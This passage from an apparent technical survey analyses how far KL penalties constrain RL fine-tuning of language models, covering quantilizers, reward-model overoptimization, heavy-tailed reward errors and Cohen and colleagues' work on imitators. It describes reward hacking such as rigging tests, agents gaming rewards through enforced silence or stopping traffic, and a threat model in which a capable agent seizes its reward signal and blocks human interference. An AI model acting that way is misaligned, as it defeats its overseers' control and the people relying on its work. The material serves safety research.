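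Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), three of whom list NVIDIA as an affiliation, checked the ProRL models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*. Across 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks, the second ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never did and failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. Some of these differences are due to luck, since a very rare success may not turn up in a given sample, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. On a hard graph-colouring task, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, yet both models solved everything within 2,048 attempts. On a few puzzle types, however, the gains lasted to the largest number of attempts tested.

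Imitation did better than reinforcement learning at widening coverage. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics dataset, once with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, and once with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 clearly beat its base model with many attempts as well as few.

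Other experiments support the view that training can produce new abilities. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports successes on visual-spatial tasks that the base model effectively never solved, though the limits found in synthetic tasks did not carry over directly to real ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training perfects small skills, which then combine into solutions absent from the base model.

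The coverage arithmetic suggests that part of the dispute is about whether to count individual steps or complete solutions. A model that is right 80% of the time at each step of a 100-step problem solves the whole problem about once in 5 billion tries, so an experiment would almost certainly record no successes. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it solves the long one 37% of the time. The training has only sharpened steps the model could already do, but the complete solution is, in practice, new. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that training sharpens what a model already does well and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

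Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues compared a pretrained start with a random one on a task small enough to allow it, in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026). They pretrained a network to recognise handwritten digits from a dataset in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, then trained it with GRPO. Coverage eventually shrank when training began from the pretrained network, but not when it began from random weights. Focusing on rare digits helped the pretrained network at first, until it began to forget the common ones.

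The random start worked because the task has one step and ten possible answers, so a blind guess is right one time in ten. Random guessing found correct answers so easily that the pretrained network's habits were mostly a hindrance. Nguyen and colleagues think something similar happens in language models. They could approximate the models' behaviour after RLVR well with a linear correction to the starting model, which gives some support to the simple policies that Foster and colleagues assume. Nguyen and colleagues' other sign of rigidity, that training changes only a small share of the weights, is weaker evidence. Shenfeld and colleagues traced such sparse changes in their own runs to rounding in a low-precision number format, and the sparsity disappeared at higher precision with no change in performance.

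### Human-like habits under heavier reinforcement learning

A policy that stays near its starting point in one run could still drift far from it over many runs. One way to measure this drift is perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. On two competition problems, Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model would readily have written similar answers. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also finds little change, in this case in how models internally represent arithmetic errors.

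The much longer ProRL training had a clearer effect. Wu and colleagues measured how well the model predicted reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4. On competition problems that neither ProRL nor its starting model could solve, perplexity rose from 8.76 to 14.91, an increase of about 0.53 nats per token, or 266 nats over a 500-token passage. On some problems that only ProRL solved, perplexity fell. Both this test and the starting model's training relied on text written by other language models, so these figures are an indirect measure of how far the model moved from human writing.

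NVIDIA's run also had a plainer readability problem. *Scaling Up RL* reports that answers suddenly grew longer in the third stage because the model kept repeating itself and failed to stop. The reward didn't require answers to end, as human writing nearly always does, and the small KL penalty didn't prevent the change. NVIDIA fixed it by penalising answers that didn't finish properly.

Reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing what its developers wanted, is harder to assess from these experiments. A program that checks only the final answer also rewards a lucky guess after bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues inspected the 25 hardest school-level problems that each model had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. A difference of one problem is too small to show whether training had an effect,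 and the check didn't measure how often the reasoning was bad.

These models had at most 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests concerned knowledge, reasoning or skill. A model could stop being polite even if its mathematical ability were fully intact. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that language models get their kindness from people, and none of these measurements shows whether heavy reinforcement learning would preserve it.

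The closeness that Shenfeld and colleagues found offers little reassurance here, because it applies only among policies that earn the reward. Suppose a coding model rigs the tests on 1% of its attempts at a hard problem and never solves it honestly. The closest policy that always passes rigs the tests every time. Its divergence from the starting model is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, barely more than the 4.5 nats needed to master the 20-step task from the pretrained start.

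## What the KL penalty guarantees, and where it fails with a human-like reference

A KL budget limits how far a given bad behaviour, such as rigging tests, can spread. This limit follows from the definition of KL divergence and depends only on the budget and on how often the reference policy already shows the behaviour, so a developer can estimate it before training.

### The event-probability bound

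Take any event that one could check for in the model's output, such as "the answer contains working instructions for a poison". Let p be its probability under the reference policy and q its probability under the new one. Now split the sum that defines the KL divergence into outputs inside the event and outputs outside it. The terms inside add up to q ln(q/p), plus q times the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions within the event. The terms outside have the same form, with 1 − q and 1 − p. Since a KL divergence is never negative, dropping the two inner ones can only lower the total:

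KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

This bound holds for every policy, however it was trained. A policy meets it exactly if it multiplies the reference probabilities of all outputs inside the event by one factor and those of all outputs outside it by another. The right-hand side is therefore the lowest KL divergence at which the event can reach probability q.

Suppose p is one in a million. A limit of 1 nat allows q to reach about 9.5%, and 10 nats allow about 76%. Making the event certain takes 13.8 nats. Small increases take very little divergence because q multiplies the logarithm. Raising the probability a thousandfold, to one in a thousand, takes 0.006 nats. To be sure that an event's probability stays below 1% under a limit of 10 nats, a developer would need a reference that gives it a probability below about one in 10⁴³⁷.

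A finite budget rules out an event only if p is zero, and language models normally give every string of tokens a nonzero probability. The bound also applies to the total divergence over all the behaviour the event covers, so barely noticeable shifts at each token of a long answer can add up to the 10 nats that allow a probability of 76%.

### Capping the ratio instead

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is an older idea for limiting optimisation, and it gives a much firmer bound. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of her work, motivates it with the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Whereas a maximiser picks the highest-scoring action available, a quantilizer ranks the actions a trusted policy might take by score and samples from the top fraction, say the top 1%, with the same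 relative probabilities the trusted policy gives them.

No action can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. A one-in-a-million event can rise to at most one in ten thousand, even if every instance of it scores in the top 1%. The quantilizer also does at most 100 times as much hidden damage on average as the trusted policy, whatever the damage consists of and however badly the score measures it. Among all policies that make no action more than 100 times as likely, the quantilizer has the highest expected score, because it makes the best-scoring actions the full 100 times as likely.

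This quantilizer's KL divergence from the trusted policy is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A developer who imposed only a 4.6-nat KL budget would permit this quantilizer, but would also permit a policy that raises the probability of the one-in-a-million event to 38%. That is almost 4,000 times the highest probability the quantilizer could give the event.

Best-of-n sampling also caps the ratio. The model writes n answers and a reward model picks one, so no answer can become more than n times as likely as before. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective has a cap too, provided that the reward has a known range. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the probability of the one-in-a-million event can rise to only 2.2%. Learned reward models usually have no such range, and training may not reach the exact optimum.

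A ratio cap restrains good behaviour as much as bad. If the trusted policy finds the correct solution one time in a million, the top-1% quantilizer finds it at most one time in ten thousand. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises further objections. A developer has to choose the fraction, and lowering it will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until something fails, possibly suddenly. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build its successors as quantilizers. The trusted distribution also has to come from somewhere. A pretrained model of human behaviour is an obvious candidate, and RLHF uses one.

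### Overoptimization curves

These bounds concern events that a developer can name in advance. Reward models also go wrong by giving slightly too much credit for length or confidence, which lowers average quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in the setting of InstructGPT. Human labels cost too much for the thousands of measurements they needed, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward in place of human judgements. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimised language models against the proxies.

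The gold reward rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for constants fitted to each proxy, the curves were

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at d = a/b. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain is zero at four times the optimal KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it is zero at e², or about 7.4, times the optimum. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers, around 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000 answers, around 10 nats. They warn that the reinforcement learning curve probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

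Bigger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size hardly beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL coefficient, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. Penalised and unpenalised runs at the same distance had about the same true quality, so the penalty had no more effect on quality than stopping early. This fits poorly with the usual account of RLHF. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between measured and real quality. Gao and colleagues caution that their findings on the penalty could be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far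 more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer can't infer much about a safe number of nats for one method from the number for the other.

DPO has the same problem, even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Quality clearly rises and then falls, but the exact shape of the curve is uncertain because a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

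How large should the budget be, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie it to the amount of preference data. Part of their proof gives the KL penalty a useful guarantee about averages. For any quantity f that depends on the output,

average of f under π ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + ln( average of e^f under π_ref )

Suppose the true quality of the reference model's answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If we replace f with a multiple of quality and choose the multiple that gives the tightest bound, we find that a budget of K nats lets average quality rise by at most σ√(2K). A negative multiple gives the same limit on how far it can fall. One nat therefore moves the average by at most 1.4 standard deviations, and 10 nats by at most 4.5. The 10-nat limit offers little protection, since an answer 4.5 standard deviations below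 average is about the worst in a quarter of a million.

The second part of the proof limits the gain by what the labellers' comparisons revealed. With M comparisons, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p now stands for the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A KL divergence above ln(1 + 2pM) nats can't raise this limit, and it may lead the policy to exploit the proxy's errors. For 300,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, that threshold is 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3 nats.

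Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain grew with the square root of ln M, as predicted, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although growth in proportion to ln M fitted nearly as well. They only selected or reweighted answers sampled from the reference model, and they list human preferences and actual policy training as future work. A budget chosen this way also protects only the average, so at 8.7 nats, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model can still reach a probability of two thirds.

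### When the reward model's errors have heavy tails

That argument depends heavily on the bell curve. A distribution has heavy tails if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as with the sizes of financial losses. If f has such a distribution, the average of e^f is infinite, so the inequality gives no finite bound.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the learned score as true quality plus an error of this kind. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They show that some policy then reaches an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

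Suppose the chance that the reference model writes an answer with an error above t points is 1/t³. A policy could behave like the reference except that, with probability 10/t, it gives one of those answers. This would raise its average score by about 10 points or more.

| Error threshold t | How often the policy uses such answers | KL if the tail is 1/t³ | KL if the tail is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
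| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with less and less KL divergence by using answers with rarer and more extreme errors. With the exponential tail, which counts as light, the policy also uses such answers less often, but they are so improbable under the reference model that the KL divergence doesn't keep falling. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy gives the reference model's ordinary answers 99.999% of the time, so true quality stays the same, yet the run would look excellent to a developer watching the score and the KL divergence.

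The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty the score and the divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about a hard cap on KL. Under a cap, a policy that already exploits the reward model occasionally can raise its score by making the exploits more severe, and it can free up KL for this by letting its other answers get worse. Quantilizers can also fail. If a system chooses at random among all answers above some score, and the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, then average quality falls back to the reference level as the threshold rises, although the cap on harm still holds.

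If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided quality itself has no upper bound. To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

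Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored about 2.6 points higher than Llama's average text, but its log probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference and gain only 0.026 points. Catastrophic Goodhart requires a huge score from text that is only modestly improbable. However, their search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

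If the errors are light-tailed, as the measurements suggest, it is unclear why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality depend on each other, and they give an example. In it, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exactly right about answers more than one point from average, but its error on the rest has a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet almost all the highest-scoring answers are mediocre ones with large positive errors, and as the score threshold rises, the average quality of the selected answers falls back to zero.

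Bounding the reward removes the heavy tail. This may be harmless for a chat assistant but not for a trading system, because clipping gives the agent the same reward for a ruinous loss as for any other loss beyond the bound.

### The chi-squared penalty

In all these cases, the KL penalty is weak because it uses the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref. When training makes an answer a million times as likely, the logarithm is only 13.8. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose penalising the ratio itself. Their coverage coefficient is the average of π/π_ref over the answers that π gives, whereas Foster and colleagues used the largest ratio. Subtracting 1 from this average gives the chi-squared divergence.

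Splitting outputs into those inside and outside an event also shows that the chi-squared divergence is at least (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)), where p is the event's probability under the reference model and q is its probability under the fine-tuned model. We can compare the measures fairly by setting each limit just high enough to permit the top-1% quantilizer, then calculating how probable the one-in-a-million event can become under each limit.

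| What the developer limits | Value for the top-1% quantilizer | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1% |
| Largest ratio | 100 | 0.01% |

The change to DPO takes one line of code. DPO's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, and the new version uses β times the sum of the ratio and its logarithm. The logarithm stays because the derivation requires some KL penalty alongside the chi-squared one. Suppose the policy gives one answer the same probability as the reference does. For the policy to make another answer 100 times as likely as the reference does, that answer's reward must be 4.6β higher under DPO and 103.6β higher under the new loss.

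Huang and colleagues connect this to pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets, which is to judge each option by the worst case that the data still allow. The labellers judged answers sampled from the reference model, so the reward model has seen little evidence about answers that the reference rarely gives, and its high scores for those answers are less trustworthy. With a chi-squared penalty, the number of comparisons needed to match some good policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas without pessimism it depends on how well they cover the worst-covered policy that training might consider. Overoptimization would then be partly the fault of an algorithm that uses its comparisons poorly. The proof assumes that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and they also prove that no algorithm can achieve the same guarantee when preferences don't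 fit any set of scores.

A chi-squared penalty can also compare two policies' occupancy measures, the share of time each policy spends in each state and action. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that this gave higher true reward than penalising differences in the choice of actions in every environment tested. The recommended penalty strength, as given in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. A fall in r from 0.9 to 0.5 roughly doubles the penalty. Developers rarely know r, because estimating it requires measurements of the true reward.

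### A reference that only approximates the people it imitates

So far we have assumed that the reference policy is safe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Developers may trust people, but the reference is a model trained to predict people, and a policy that stays close to the model isn't necessarily close to how people behave.

Unlike ordinary distance, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a policy can be close to the model, and the model close to human behaviour, while the policy is far from human behaviour. Suppose people never do a certain thing, but the training data can't rule it out and the model gives it a 1% chance. The divergence of the people from the model is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the model is excellent by the measure used in pretraining. A policy that copies the model exactly has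 zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people, because it does the thing 1% of the time and they never do.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that, for an ideal learner, more data would not fix a 1% error. Their learner is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical form of Bayesian prediction that no real computer can run. It considers every program that could be generating the data and gives each a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then discards or downgrades programs as their predictions fail. Trained on human actions, it is about as general and rigorous an imitator as one could define.

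The theorem applies once something happens that has never happened before. From then on, for any target below the maximum achievable utility, some policy exceeds the target while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed number of bits, Δ. (One bit is 0.69 nats.) Δ is the length of the code needed to describe the event, the utility function and a number that sets the target, plus a small constant.

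The proof pairs each program that predicts human actions with a twin. The twin behaves like the original until the new event occurs, then searches for the actions with the highest utility and predicts those. It is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times as large. The two make identical predictions before the event, so no amount of earlier data can change their relative weights. When the event occurs, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's weight is therefore on twins that predict reward-maximising behaviour. This means the imitator assigns every sequence of such actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward maximiser assigns it, so the KL divergence can't exceed Δ bits.

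If 200 bits are enough, the divergence is at most 139 nats over the rest of the agent's life, or an average of 0.00014 nats per action over a million actions. The agent can also copy the imitator exactly until something new happens, which adds nothing to the divergence. An imitator that gives more weight to short programs will be slow to rule out "find what scores highest and do it", because that program is short, while one that describes actual human behaviour would be enormous.

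More training data raises the KL penalty only by making new events harder to describe, and this happens very slowly. Some future date always has a short description, for the same reason that 10¹⁰⁰ is easier to write down than most smaller numbers. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

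The result is alarming only if getting near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that a capable agent in the real world could secure such reward permanently only by taking control of the reward signal and keeping people from interfering. An agent too weak to find that strategy, or one whose best strategy is harmless, wouldn't become dangerous this way.

Limiting total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, instead of KL divergence wouldn't solve the problem. The only actions to gain probability would be reward-maximising ones, even with a perfect model of the trusted person. The chi-squared divergence looks more promising. At a Δ of 20 bits, the theorem's argument keeps the KL divergence below 13.9 nats, but it keeps the chi-squared divergence only below about a million. A chi-squared limit could therefore exclude policies that a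 KL budget allows, although the proof doesn't show that it would.

### The silent teacher

No existing language model is a Solomonoff inductor, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder form of the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open pretrained model. They set up a conversation in which Mixtral wrote a student's lines and a policy that started from Mixtral's predictions wrote a teacher's. The policy earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

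The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. So they built a policy network whose total KL divergence over an episode can't exceed a set budget, and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The trained agents mostly said nothing, although they could also have earned reward by being kind and encouraging teachers. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one episode. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few turns to establish mutual silence. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing between turns to fit in more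 of them. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the spacing change, and the agent only partly succeeded in keeping the student quiet.

GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82.3% of pairs. The base model's teaching was more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent's in 96% of comparisons.

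By the event-probability bound, if an agent within 10 nats of Mixtral almost always shows a behaviour, that behaviour must have a probability of at least about one in 22,000 under Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind has a teacher who repeatedly answers a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people whose text trained Mixtral, even though it was within 10 nats of Mixtral itself. They didn't measure how often human teachers do this, so the conclusion depends on their judgement.

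They also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL per token. This did not bring the agents' behaviour closer to Mixtral's. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch.

Cohen and colleagues admit that their theorem concerns an unrealistic algorithm and that both Mixtral and their agent were too weak to test it directly. The theorem's dangerous policy is simple because maximising reward is simple, whereas the silence in their experiment is simple for other reasons. The experiment also involved no unprecedented event. They ran three agents with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it learned to get much less reward than the others. The judged comparisons therefore cover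 only agents that succeeded in optimising the reward, and they overstate how reliably a 10-nat budget leads to silence. A single language model, already dated in 2024, judged all the comparisons. The experiment does support the intermediate steps of the argument, that an imitator leaves some probability on simple behaviour that people hardly ever show, and that reinforcement learning can find this behaviour and make it permanent at a small KL cost.

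### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but using a pessimistic imitator as the reference. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all the models not yet ruled out, so an action gets some probability if any of them allows it. A pessimistic imitator uses only the most plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

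Suppose two models of a human operator remain plausible. One gives the actions "wait", "repair" and "override" probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%. The other gives them 60%, 30% and 10%. Averaging the two equally gives "override" a 5% probability. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities for each action, which gives 60%, 30% and 0%, and asks a person what to do the remaining 10% of the time.

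If the set of models is large enough, then with high probability it contains the true model of the demonstrator at every step. When it does, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so any policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. A limit on KL divergence from the imitator therefore also limits divergence from the demonstrator, which an ordinary imitator can't guarantee because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Under any finite limit, the policy can't take actions that the demonstrator would never take.

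The obvious drawback is that a person has to remain available to help. An earlier result by Cohen and two other colleagues shows that the chance of asking falls towards zero, because the cubes of the probabilities have a finite sum over infinite time. The agent could still ask many questions. If the chance fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, for example, the result would hold and the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps. In very unfamiliar situations, the plausible models may agree on nothing, and then the agent can't act without help.

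Nobody can run this imitator either. Cohen and colleagues say that tractable versions may need new ideas. They are reluctant to endorse a simple ensemble of models where failure could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also accept that tying an agent to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people, but they hope for decent superhuman performance without catastrophe.

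Even if the reference were a perfect model of the demonstrators, the KL penalty would exclude only what they never do. The people who wrote the web have, between them, lied, flattered, cheated on tests and written malware. If they do something one time in a million, a perfect model gives it a probability of 10⁻⁶, and a KL budget of 10 nats still allows the trained policy to do it up to 76% of the time.

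## What the KL penalty secures when the reference is not human-like

A developer with no model of human behaviour can still use a KL penalty. The reference could be a policy that chooses at random, a recent version of the agent's own policy, a hand-written controller, or a network fitted to a few demonstrations. The penalty works the same way in each case, but it keeps the agent close to very different behaviour.

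### A uniform reference

If the reference gives each of n actions a probability of 1/n, the divergence simplifies to

KL(π ‖ uniform) = Σ π(a) × ln( n × π(a) ) = ln n − H(π)

where H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. Since ln n is a constant, penalising divergence from a uniform reference amounts to giving the agent a bonus for entropy. This is the objective of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for robot control, as Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, point out.

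With a uniform reference, the weights in the tap example at β = 1 are e⁰, e¹ and e³. The optimal policy gives the plumber answer a probability of 0.04, the tighten answer 0.11 and the washer answer 0.84, compared with 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12 under the pretrained reference. Reward alone now determines the order, even when the reward is wrong. Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores a fourth answer, a dangerous repair, at 4. With the uniform reference, the optimal policy gives that answer 70% of the time. With a pretrained reference that gave it one time in a million, the optimal policy would give it about three times in 100,000.

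The penalty for always choosing one action is ln n, whichever action it is. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the penalty for always writing one particular 100-token answer is 1,082 nats, whether the answer is a good repair guide or gibberish.

A uniform reference isn't neutral either, because it depends on how the developer lists the actions. If the list contains ten wordings of the plumber answer instead of one, each with a reward of 0, the answer's total probability rises from 4% to 30%.

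The entropy bonus helps an agent that starts from random weights because it keeps the agent trying different actions. In *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) describe a uniform reference as the least informative choice and consider this kind of search too risky and slow for real robots.

### DPO-style learning without a reference

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) presents a close relative of DPO that has no reference policy in its loss. The method trains policies from comparisons between segments, which are short sequences of states and actions. It assumes that people judge a segment by how good its actions were, rather than by how much reward it collected. For example, if a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a door, two segments that end short of the door both collect nothing, but people will prefer the one in which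 the robot moved towards it. The advantage A*(s, a) captures this difference by measuring how much worse action a is, in state s, than acting optimally.

With an entropy bonus of strength α, the optimal policy is π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a)/α), so A* equals α ln π*. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss for one comparison:

−ln σ( α Σ γᵗ ln π_θ(a⁺ₜ | s⁺ₜ) − α Σ γᵗ ln π_θ(a⁻ₜ | s⁻ₜ) )

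The plus signs mark the segment the labeller chose and the minus signs the other, while γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case in which the segments are one step long and start from the same state. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a KL-regularized version that brings back a reference policy.

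In the tap example, DPO with a reference could match the labellers' 95% preference for the washer answer and still give the plumber answer more often. Without the reference's offset, at α = 1, the policy can match that preference only by giving the washer answer about 20 times as often as the plumber answer.

The comparisons still don't fully determine the policy. If labellers compared only those two answers, a policy that gives the tighten answer 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% between the other two in a ratio of 20 to 1 has exactly the same loss as the optimal policy. DPO's loss has a similar problem, but its network normally starts from a pretrained model, which already assigns reasonable probabilities to answers nobody compared.

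Hejna and colleagues fill the gap with the behaviour in their dataset. They multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number λ between 0 and 1, which lowers the loss when the policy makes both segments more likely. Without λ, the optimal policy in the tap example and the policy that nearly always says "tighten" both had a loss of 0.05. With λ = 0.5, the optimal policy has a loss of 0.22 and the other has a loss of 1.19. They also first trained the policy to imitate every segment in the dataset, good or bad, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

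That dataset came from simulated robot arms whose policies succeeded about half the time, and a fully trained agent supplied the preferences in place of people. When each segment appeared in only one comparison and the policy could observe the state directly, the method beat earlier ones on five of six tasks. Hejna and colleagues also tried PPO with a KL penalty, which was very sensitive to the penalty's coefficient and did not consistently beat their method, despite 3.84 million extra steps of interaction. Results were mixed on simulated walking and hopping with 100 or 500 real human preferences.

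### The agent's own previous policy

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and PPO use the policy from just before each update as the reference. TRPO caps the KL divergence between the old and new policies, while PPO approximates the cap with clipping or a penalty. The old policy generated the training data, so estimates of which actions are good are reliable only for policies close to it.

When the reference moves after each update, the KL penalty limits the size of each step but not the total distance. Suppose each update is allowed 0.02 nats, and training repeatedly favours an action that starts with a probability of one in a million. The action's probability can exceed 50% after nine updates and reach 98% after 15. Those 15 steps add up to only 0.3 nats, yet the final policy is 13.4 nats from the first one. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so the divergences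 of many small steps in one direction add up to far less than the divergence between the first and last policies.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan used PPO to control some of the cars on a simulated highway on-ramp, while a model of human driving controlled the rest. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the agent trained on a proxy, the average speed of all vehicles. PPO's KL target was 0.02 nats, and training ran for 250 rounds. An agent with no other penalty learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. The cars behind it could no longer merge, so traffic on the highway sped up. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the reference driver to −57,000.

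### A hand-built controller

Some controllers that engineers have written for machines come with safety guarantees. If a robot-arm controller never exceeds a certain speed, a policy with a finite KL divergence from it can't exceed that speed either. This is a useful guarantee, and it doesn't require any data about people.

A hand-built controller usually picks exactly one action in each state, so any departure from it has an infinite divergence and the agent can't improve on it. To allow some learning, a developer can add random variation around the controller's choice, often drawn from a bell curve. Every action then has some probability, and the width of the curve determines how large the penalty is for a given departure. Suppose a controller keeps a two-second gap to the car in front, and the developer adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds. A policy that aims for 1.5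 seconds with the same variation has a divergence of 2 nats per decision. If the developer doubles the standard deviation for both, the divergence falls to 0.5 nats. A policy that aims for 2.5 seconds has the same divergence as one that aims for 1.5, although only the shorter gap increases the risk of a crash.

Rana and colleagues describe hand-built controllers as cautious but often far from optimal, and assume rather than prove that the controllers are safe. They say a KL penalty gives "limited safety guarantees" during training. The penalty appears only in the training objective, so a robot can still take a dangerous action and be penalised for it afterwards. Their alternative combines the controller's action with the learned policy's while the robot is running, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. The controller is meant to dominate in unfamiliar situations.

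A strong penalty can also prevent the agent from outperforming a mediocre reference controller. Some researchers relax the penalty during training, but Rana and colleagues note that it is hard to choose how fast to relax it.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

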